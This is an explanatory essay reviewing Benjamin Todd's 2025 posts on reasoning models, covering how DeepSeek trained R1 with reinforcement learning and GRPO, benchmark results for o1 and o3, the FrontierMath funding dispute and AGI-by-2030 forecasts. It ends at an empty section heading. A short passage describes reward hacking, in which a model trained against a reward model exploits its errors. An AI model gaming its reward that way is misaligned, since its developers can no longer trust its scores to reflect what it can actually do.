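# Benjamin Todd on reasoning models as a new AI paradigm

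## Who Benjamin Todd is, and how reasoning models are trained

Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on them. He was its chief executive for ten years and is now its president, and he writes on Substack about advanced AI and what to do about it. His February 2025 essay there, *Teaching AI to reason*, argued that the year's most important story was a change in how companies train language models, and that most people had missed it. Companies were using reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward, to create reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

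Todd has an Oxford degree in physics and philosophy, and he wrote the essay for a broad audience. He is not an AI researcher, but he lists among his consulting clients an AI-focused hedge fund and Epoch AI, a research group whose mathematics benchmark appears in the essay. Five of his posts are relevant to what follows.

- 8 February 2025: *Gary Marcus says AI can't do things it can already do*, a reply to a prominent critic of language models.
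- 12 February 2025: *Teaching AI to reason*.
- 20 March 2025: *The most important graph in AI right now*, about the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.
- 6 April 2025: *The case for AGI by 2030*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which in Todd's February essay means an AI that does most knowledge work tasks better than most humans. (Todd dates the original article to March; April is the date of the Substack copy.)
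- 24 October 2026: *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, in which he scores his own forecasts and other people's.

### The supposed plateau of late 2024

For several years language models had improved mainly because companies made them larger and trained them on more text. By late 2024 many commentators thought this had stopped working. Gary Marcus, the critic in Todd's first post, said in his Twitter biography that he had warned in 2022 that scaling would stop working.

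Early in 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT a series of questions and published its mistakes, including a table of US states that left several out. Todd replied that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 with no training in reasoning. Todd gave the same request to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model then available for $20 a month, and got all 50 states, though he expected that some errors remained in the data. A handful of prompts is not much of a test, and Todd agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not work well yet. But the difference between the models explains how two people could look at "ChatGPT" in the same fortnight and disagree about whether AI was improving.

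There was also some support for the plateau view. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 met a muted reception. Raschka suggested in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that one reason was that their makers had used no explicit reinforcement learning for reasoning. The older training method alone may well have been producing smaller gains than people hoped. The fast gains were coming from the newer one. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced results for its successor, o3, in December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download, with a paper on how it was made. By the end of that year Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was describing this kind of training as the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

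### From predicting text to checking answers

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of writing. This produces a base model. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

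Developers therefore train it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. There is no single correct answer, so the score has to represent a judgement of qualities such as clarity and completeness.

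The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough against it will learn to exploit its errors. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's training runs, the score from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while the language model's performance on programming problems fell.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, so it doesn't need the second model. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of software extract the final answer from the response and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the program against a set of tests, so it can accept many different correct solutions.

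This reward teaches the model to produce a better chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. Writing the steps down helps because a language model generates one token at a time and takes its earlier output as input, so later steps can use earlier results. A longer chain also uses more test-time compute, the computation done while answering a question. Before 2024, users had already prompted models to write chains of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, and developers had trained models on worked solutions by humans. But training a model to imitate human solutions does little to push it toward better methods than the ones it was shown.

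### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so Todd had to guess at several steps in his essay. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest early account of a reasoning model at this level. The DeepSeek team first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no human-written solutions to imitate. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back.

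During training, a short template has the model write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward has two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format. DeepSeek's collection of reasoning problems included 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them automatically. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought that reaches the right number through a mistake earns as much as a sound one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns this reward a quarter of the time.

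At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps this comes to about 5.3 million answers. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turned the rewards into changes to the model. For each answer it computes an "advantage", which measures how much better the answer did than the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

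Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. To keep these changes under control, the method limits how much the training objective can improve by making a single answer more probable within an update. It also adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

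Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, normally needs another large model to estimate, partway through an answer, how good the finished answer will be. Guo and colleagues argue that this is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. When they compared the two algorithms on a smaller model, PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that it takes less computing power and needs less tuning.

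### A worked example, and why weaker models could not learn this way

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. (The format reward can be ignored if all eight earn it, because it raises each reward and the mean by the same amount.) The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433.

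- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

The model shifts towards whatever it did in the two successful attempts. If only one of the eight had been correct, that answer would have had an advantage of +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The same happens if all eight are right, so developers need problems of suitable difficulty.) This is essentially Todd's explanation for why the method seemed not to work before 2023. If each step of reasoning is too unreliable, the chain soon goes wrong, and without some correct answers there is nothing to reinforce.

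By rough arithmetic, a fairly ordinary improvement in the base model could take reinforcement learning from almost no signal to plenty. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish correctly about once in 1,250 attempts, and only 1.3% of batches of 16 answers will contain a success. At 90% per step, it will succeed in 12% of attempts, and 87% of batches will contain at least one correct answer.

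The evidence broadly supports Todd here. Lambert reports that several sources suggest this training became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Before any reinforcement learning, R1-Zero could already solve 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a demanding competition for American high school students. DeepSeek's researchers credit the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, and acknowledge that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models. But "didn't work" is a little too strong for the earlier period. Lambert describes projects from 2022 and 2023, such as the "self-taught reasoner", that trained models on chains of thought leading to correct answers. They got results, but their methods did not scale in the same way.

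### What the training achieved

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem and took the most common one, it reached 86.7%. Its responses grew longer without any reward for length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues emphasize an "aha moment" when the model began to interrupt itself and reconsider. This may not have been entirely spontaneous, since "wait" became common after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length. They attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

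R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought and was poor at ordinary writing. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. These came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational style.
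2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 good ones, added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time including reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

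DeepSeek gave R1 much of its human-sounding manner. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 uses "I" because DeepSeek thought users would prefer it. The researchers warn that the vivid style could lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The table compares both models with the December 2024 version of o1 and with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. GPQA Diamond tests models on graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified on fixing real software bugs, and AlpacaEval 2.0 on open-ended requests.

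| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% win rate) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | – |

The gains are very uneven. The score doubled in competition mathematics but rose by only seven points in fixing real software. The researchers explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software because each attempt takes a long time to test. R1-Zero's weak result on open-ended requests suggests that training on checkable problems did not by itself make a model good at other tasks.

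DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost only $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This does not include pretraining the base model. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. This technique, called distillation, gave them strong reasoning abilities with no reinforcement learning of their own.

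The method depends on having a check that the model cannot game. For tasks like writing, which lack such a check, DeepSeek had to use human annotation and reward models. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. Guo and colleagues expected machines to surpass humans at any task with a reliable verifier, but they called scaling up pure reinforcement learning "an open challenge" for tasks without one.

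## February 2025: the essay on teaching AI to reason

In *Teaching AI to reason*, Todd argued that reinforcement learning had already made models much better at science, mathematics and coding by the end of 2024, and that companies had barely begun to use it. He thought it could bring "beyond-human capabilities in coding and scientific reasoning within two years". AI research needs the same skills, so he expected these advances to speed up further progress in AI.

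### The benchmark scores

Most of his evidence came from benchmarks, standard sets of problems on which researchers compare models. The table gives scores for GPT-4o and for the reasoning models o1 and o3. OpenAI announced most of the o3 results in December 2024, about four months before it released the model. (The o1 figures for GPQA and Codeforces date from September 2024. DeepSeek's comparison, given earlier, used a later version.)

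| Test | What it measures | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (%) | Graduate-level science questions | 50.6 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | Fixing real software bugs | – | 48.9 | 71.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 808 | 1673 | 2727 |
| FrontierMath (%) | Unpublished problems by expert mathematicians | 2 at most | 2 at most | 25 |
| ARC-AGI (%) | Visual pattern puzzles | 5 | 32 | 76–87 |
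| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | Expert questions in over 100 subjects | 3.3 | 9.1 | 26.6 (with web browsing) |

Todd started with GPQA, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even after an average of more than half an hour on the web. Companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. Todd writes that GPT-4 was barely better than guessing in mid-2023, o1 then reached about 70%, roughly level with PhDs, and o3 passed them.

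He had the direction right, but the jump from reinforcement learning was smaller than this suggests. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck. GPT-4o then reached 50.6% with no training in reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), so the new method can account only for the rise from about 51% to 77%. Scores rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. OpenAI recruited PhD-level experts for comparison and found that o1 beat them, though it cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. The reported scores appear accurate, since Epoch AI later compared companies' GPQA figures for top models with its own and found no significant differences.

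SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, most of which Todd said would take a person under an hour. He concluded that o3 was "basically as good as professional software engineers" at such discrete tasks. This seems generous to me for a 72% score, especially as OpenAI gave its models five tries at each fix. The coding contest result is stronger. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended, and an early version of o3 scored 2724. That would put it among the top 200 or so human competitors. But contest problems come with automatic tests, which makes them close to ideal for this kind of training.

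Todd also wrote that o3 gained another 20% over o1 on high school competition mathematics. The slides Willison described during the announcement showed a rise of 13 points, from 83.3% to 96.7%. But the 83.3% came from taking the most common of 64 answers. A single answer from o1 was right 74.4% of the time, so Todd's number is fair if he was comparing against that.

### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

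The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The puzzles are fairly easy for people but were very hard for language models. Todd presented o3's result as an answer to critics who said such models could not really reason.

Lambert went through the high cost of these results in *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a post in his newsletter Interconnects published on the day of the announcement. o3 scored 76% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87% with 1,024 attempts, which he estimated cost roughly $5,000 per puzzle. Todd acknowledged in a footnote that o3 cost more than a human, but replied that the cost of running models was falling 3- to 10-fold a year and that even the cheaper setting showed a large gain. Both points are reasonable.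 A footnote in Lambert's post is more awkward for Todd's argument. A large collection of cheap programs from a public competition could by then score 81% on the private puzzles, so a high score evidently did not require a reasoning model.

The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different version from the one that had set the record in December. In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the released version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. It scored under 3% on the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

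For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected very difficult questions from specialists around the world. They first tried each question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. Todd quoted scores of 3% for GPT-4o, 9% for o1 and 27% for deep research, an OpenAI agent that spends up to half an hour searching the web and writing a report. OpenAI had released deep research ten days before his essay.

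One reader called the chart of these scores "super misleading" because deep research could use the internet and the others could not. Todd replied that he was pretty sure o1 and Google's Gemini had internet access too. The reader answered that people could use them that way, but that the testers almost certainly had not. The reader was right, since the table of scores in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) marks only deep research as having browsing and programming tools. So the 27% reflects both better reasoning and the ability to look things up. The best score without tools was 13%, from o3-mini on the text-only questions. Another reader defended the chart because using the internet is itself a useful skill. That is true, but Todd was using the chart to show how fast progress was.

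His own footnote to the result holds up better. In it, he explains that earlier models had failed these questions, so the first model of a new type was likely to show a bump, and that he did not expect progress to continue at that pace.

### FrontierMath and the released o3

The most striking result in the essay was on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, had predicted that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Six weeks after the benchmark appeared, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of its problems.

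In January, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would not get the solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

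Todd mentioned the controversy in a footnote and said he still expected o3 to be much better than previous models. Epoch AI's own test supports that expectation, but the score was less than half the earlier figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported that the released o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI said OpenAI might have used better software around the model, let it think for longer, or run it on a different selection of problems (180 in the older version of the benchmark, against 290 in the newer one). An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. None of these explanations requires cheating, but they do mean that in February 2025 Todd was describing a model that customers never got to use.

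In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark that fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A wrong answer key usually makes a model look worse than it is, so these errors may have lowered the early scores, even if other problems inflated them. I would treat both 10% and 25% as rough.

Todd complained that the media had entirely ignored these results, and noted that the *Wall Street Journal* ran a front-page story about GPT-5 on the day OpenAI announced o3. "Entirely" is too strong, since *Fortune*, for one, discussed o3's score, though in a story about a benchmarking scandal.

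### Did o3 use tree search?

Todd guessed that o3 was o1 with more reinforcement learning and "perhaps" tree search, which he described as generating 10 or 100 solutions and picking the one that appears most often. That method is majority voting. Tree search branches at intermediate steps, scores the unfinished lines of reasoning and extends the promising ones, much as a chess program does. Chollet, whom Willison quoted at the time, also speculated that o3 searched over possible chains of thought, guided by some kind of evaluator model.

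Lambert thought there was no evidence for this beyond hearsay, and his arithmetic is persuasive. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, $5,000 buys about 80 million tokens, far too many for one chain of thought. That comes to about 78,000 tokens for each of 1,024 separate attempts, which is plausible for a model that simply writes out its reasoning. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he also explained how OpenAI could have drawn its charts of accuracy against thinking time without any search, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by how much computation they used and averaging the scores in each group.

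OpenAI's paper on competitive programming, published the same month as Todd's essay, suggests that reasoning models have little need for a hand-built search. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's engineers designed an elaborate procedure for a version of o1, which wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points, well short of the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. On the same problems, o3 later scored 396 with a much simpler method. It made 1,024 attempts and submitted the 50 that used the most computation. During training, o3 had developed its own ways of checking its programs, such as writing a slow but reliable version and comparing its output with that of the fast one.

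So Todd was probably wrong about tree search, but the correction strengthens his argument, because more reinforcement learning had replaced a hand-designed procedure.

### Why he expected more

The method was also cheap. Todd estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 had cost about $1 million, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each afford $1 billion, a 1,000-fold increase. DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 implies an even larger possible increase. But the leading companies were already past DeepSeek's level. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased the computation for both training and thinking another tenfold and still saw clear gains. The scores Todd quoted therefore probably already reflected some of his 1,000-fold increase.

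A larger training run needs more training data, and Todd described a flywheel for producing it. Developers give a model 100,000 maths problems and train the next model on only the correct solutions. That model solves harder problems, which gives more solutions to train on. DeepSeek had already completed one round of this process when training R1. Distillation into smaller models would make each round cheaper and faster.

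Todd argued that checking the answers prevents "model collapse", in which models get worse by training on their own output. I think he was mostly right, because the check adds information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts worked. But he went too far in saying that the whole chain of reasoning is then "known to be correct", since the check covers only the final answer. The flywheel also needs a supply of harder problems with checkable answers. For less checkable work, such as business strategy or writing tweets, Todd expected the method to work more slowly because the rewards would be noisier.

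### What longer thinking buys

Todd's next reason was that a trained model does better if it thinks for longer. He wrote that OpenAI could have o1 think 100 times longer than normal and get "linear increases in accuracy". A reader pointed out that the chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic, which means that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the thinking time.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right with its normal amount of thinking, and every tenfold increase adds 15 points:

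accuracy = 40 + 15 × log₁₀(thinking time as a multiple of normal)

| Thinking time | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.01 | 40% |
| 10 times | $0.10 | 55% |
| 100 times | $1 | 70% |
| 1,000 times | $10 | 85% |

The first 15 points cost an extra 9 cents and the last 15 cost an extra $9. If accuracy rose in a straight line with thinking time, and the first tenfold increase added 15 points, a hundredfold increase would add 165, which is impossible. o3's actual results on ARC-AGI were less favourable than my invented ones. About 172 times as much computation raised the score by 11 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase.

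Todd accepted the correction. He replied that extra thinking "isn't especially explosive" and mainly brings more advanced abilities forward by one or two years. The essay had illustrated this with an example. If a model in 2028 can answer some question for $1, you might get the same answer in 2026 by paying $100,000 for an earlier model to think 100,000 times longer. Few users would pay that, but it could be worth it for an important scientific or engineering question. He based the comparison on a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that 100,000 times more thinking is worth about as much as 1,000 times more training computation, or roughly one generation of models.

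The example goes beyond the evidence. Todd cited gains from thinking 100 times longer, and the example assumes they continue for another factor of 1,000. A wider problem, which the exchange with the reader did not cover, is that OpenAI's chart for *training* computation also has a logarithmic axis. If that pattern held, using 1,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning would produce three more steps of similar size. Three steps could still be a lot, given how much o1 had improved on GPT-4o.

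### Agents and AI research

Longer and more reliable reasoning should also help AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step projects. An early mistake can waste all the work that follows, so Todd expected better planning and self-checking to remove a large bottleneck. His example, deep research, fits well because OpenAI trained it on browsing tasks with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1.

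He cared most about agents that could do AI research. Such research takes place on computers, has measurable results and, in his view, is held back by a shortage of software engineering. METR had built a set of difficult research engineering tasks, such as fine-tuning a model or predicting the result of an experiment. With two hours per task, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than human experts, even in simple agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools). GPT-4o had beaten the experts only with a 30-minute limit. Humans still won when they had four hours or more, presumably because they made better use of the extra time.

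Todd then asked what would happen over the next two years if companies replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the base model, gave it up to 1,000 times more reinforcement learning and put it in better scaffolding. He thought the trend, if it continued, "could easily" produce a model that beat human experts at AI engineering over 8 or 16 hours, which would be close to having mid-level engineers on demand.

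This could set off a feedback loop in which better AI adds research effort, which finds better algorithms, which make better AI. But the remaining improvements get harder to find. If the added effort outpaces the growing difficulty, progress accelerates until it reaches some limit; otherwise it settles down. Todd put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly 50%, citing the historical returns to investment in AI research. He thought such a loop could lead to full AGI and then superintelligence within a couple of years.

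The 50% applies only once AI can do the engineering work, so it is not his probability of an intelligence explosion by a given date. The loop also matters less if experiments are limited by chips rather than engineers, and Todd admitted that nobody knew how much the extra engineers would speed things up. He also described a slower route, in which revenue from useful AI pays for more chips to run more AI. He thought the number of AI agents could easily grow tenfold a year this way, and that some could work on robotics.

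### The predictions

Todd's forecasts run to about February 2027, and he was more confident in some than in others.

- **"Quite likely" within two years:** AI agents with beyond-human abilities in coding tasks that take several hours, and that can answer researcher-level questions in mathematics and science.
- **"May" happen:** AI starts to solve problems that have so far eluded humans.
- **"Could" happen in two years:** reinforcement learning and agents lead straight to AGI.

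He did not expect the last of these. He thought AGI would "most likely" take longer, because of a long tail of problems with reliability, perception and the lack of a physical body. He expected inertia, regulation and shortages of computing power to slow its use further. He quoted the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all become more optimistic that winter, but said they were probably too optimistic, as they had been before.

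The essay gives no probabilities except for the feedback loop, and "researcher-level" could describe anything from a hard exam question to an open problem. But Todd was clear enough that people should expect further dramatic progress by default, and that it could be faster than the recent trend in science, coding and mathematics.

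## March to December 2025: the case for AGI by 2030 and the objections

The February essay gave few dates beyond the next two years. In March 2025 Todd looked further ahead in two pieces. In one he extrapolated the trend in a METR graph to the end of 2028, and in the other he asked whether the forces driving that trend could last that long.

### The time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Its main graph shows the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Length means how long a person takes, so a model may finish a one-hour task in minutes. Todd described the tasks as the AI research problems from his February essay, about 100 challenges in software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and some quick computer chores. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person a few seconds, GPT-4 a few minutes, and o1 just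 under an hour.

METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Todd extrapolated this to multi-week tasks by late 2028 and multi-month projects two years later. His arithmetic works, since a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would double 6.4 times in the 45 months to the end of 2028, reaching about 86 hours, or two working weeks. In its announcement (2025), which has the same title, METR predicted a little more vaguely that agents would be able to do a large fraction of software tasks lasting days or weeks "in under five years".

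Todd added that by late 2028 models would handle multi-day tasks with close to 100% reliability. That goes well beyond the data. In its paper, METR found that horizons were roughly five times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. On the same trend, models in late 2028 would handle tasks of about 17 hours, or two working days, and would still fail one attempt in five.

Todd thought the graph also explained why models that could beat PhDs at science questions had automated so little. Most jobs involve long, loosely defined projects that require a lot of context and coordination with other people. METR's tasks are tidier because they need clear criteria for success. When METR rated its tasks for "messiness", it found that models did much worse on the messier ones but were improving at a similar rate on those too. None of the tasks was as messy as original research. Todd thought the trend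 would more likely than not continue until 2028. He also thought it might fail because RL could work well for one-hour tasks but stop working at some greater length, where a good reward is harder to design.

### The four drivers

*The case for AGI by 2030* gives Todd's reasons for expecting the trend to last and attributes recent progress to pretraining, RL, test-time compute and agent scaffolding.

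Todd estimated that the computation companies used for pretraining was growing about 4-fold each year, and that better algorithms were making it 3 times as effective each year. Together, these increase "effective" computation 12-fold a year, or about 250,000-fold over five years. He therefore expected that by around 2028 someone would have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective computation of GPT-4, as large a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It would cost about $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay out of a year's profits.

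For RL, he repeated his estimate that companies could spend 1,000 times more than DeepSeek had. His table of drivers gives a 40,000-fold increase by 2028, followed by a question mark. A footnote lists the factors that would produce it: 1,000 times more money, chips 4 times more efficient, and algorithms 100 times more efficient, partly offset by models 10 times larger and so more expensive to run.

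On test-time compute, Todd guessed that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute, while o1 and R1 could produce as much reasoning as a person writes in an hour. He expected models that could think for a month, and then a year. Developers could also train a new model to immediately give the answers its predecessor had needed a long time to reach, let the new model think for longer, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in essentially this way.

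He called agents the most uncertain driver. Errors compound for agents, as in chains of thought, so small gains in reliability could matter a lot. If reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%. But a few stubborn weaknesses could make agents useless for many jobs. Todd expected at least one more driver to appear by 2028, because an advance like reasoning models had appeared every year or two.

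He then extended the recent trend on each benchmark to the end of 2026. A benchmark is "saturated" when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models.

| Test | End of 2024 | Todd's rough projection for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | 40% to saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | Saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | About 90% | Saturated |
| FrontierMath | 25% | 50% to saturated |
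| METR's AI research problems | Better than experts given 2 hours | Better than experts given 10–100 hours |
| Time horizon | 30 minutes | 6 hours |

The six-hour time horizon figure is fairly cautious. Doubling every seven months turns 30 minutes into about five and a half hours over two years. The figure therefore assumes hardly any acceleration, although Todd had noticed that the trend was faster in the previous year.

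### Why 2030 matters

All four drivers depend on more computing power and more researchers, and Todd argued that neither could keep growing at the current rate much beyond 2030. After the $10 billion training runs, another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At the current level of sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce 5 times more, but 50 times more would be very hard. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, and the supply of talented people would eventually run out.

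So either AI becomes good enough by about 2028–2032 to do AI research and pay for its own growth, or progress slows. Todd seems to have overstated the slowdown. He wrote that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, progress on the scale of GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years rather than two and a half. But growth at 50% a year takes 2.7 times as long as tripling to reach the same point, so the figure should be about 7 years. A later revision of the article has a more reasonable estimate, that two years of progress would take five to seven.

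Todd put the two scenarios at roughly 50:50, though his estimate for the faster one varied between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". He was forecasting AI with transformative effects, especially on AI research, and thought AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than people might well take longer. The October 2026 revision, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, "absent a major pause". It also puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at above 50%. The fall from 50% to 40% is well within the range of Todd's earlier estimates, so it is too small to mean much.

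### Work without an answer key

Todd's article includes what he considered the best case against AGI by 2030. AI might become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but remain poor at long, messy ones, because nobody can check the results quickly enough to use them as rewards in training. If coding is half of an engineer's job and becomes ten times faster, the engineer's total output rises by only about 80%.

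A climate modeller had made a similar point in a comment on the February essay, saying that people who work on climate prediction do not find out quickly which methods work well and disagree about which to use. The commenter expected reasoning models to become very good at writing code to a precise specification, but saw no reason to expect the same in fields like this, or in organisational politics. Todd agreed with this description and said it was still unclear how useful such models would be, how far their skills would spread to other work, and how well RL would do with weaker rewards. He had only thin evidence that the skills did spread, a podcast host's claim that o1 had improved at legal reasoning.

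Matthew Barnett developed the objection in his Epoch AI essay *The promise of reasoning models*. He expected RL to make AI superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks", where pretraining supplies the relevant knowledge and software can easily check the answer. He gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would beat top mathematicians at proving or disproving arbitrary statements, with 30 days for each. This was a bolder forecast than any Todd had made about mathematics. But Barnett thought most paid work was different. Video editing, for example, takes judgement that is much harder to find online than instructions for the software, and getting feedback on each cut is slow and expensive. He therefore expected AI to outdo the best mathematicians while still struggling to operate office software, and he did not expect reasoning models to automate AI research end to end within a few years.

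The evidence from 2025 mostly favoured Barnett. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled the hope that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work, as training models to follow instructions had. Reasoning models improved greatly at mathematics, logic and coding but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. When agents did improve around the end of the year, Wiblin attributed it to Anthropic training its models specifically on those kinds of task. This closes off the quickest route to AGI, in which training on mathematics and code also produces general competence, and leaves a slower one, in which companies build training tasks for one kind of work after another.

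### Ord on the price of more reinforcement learning

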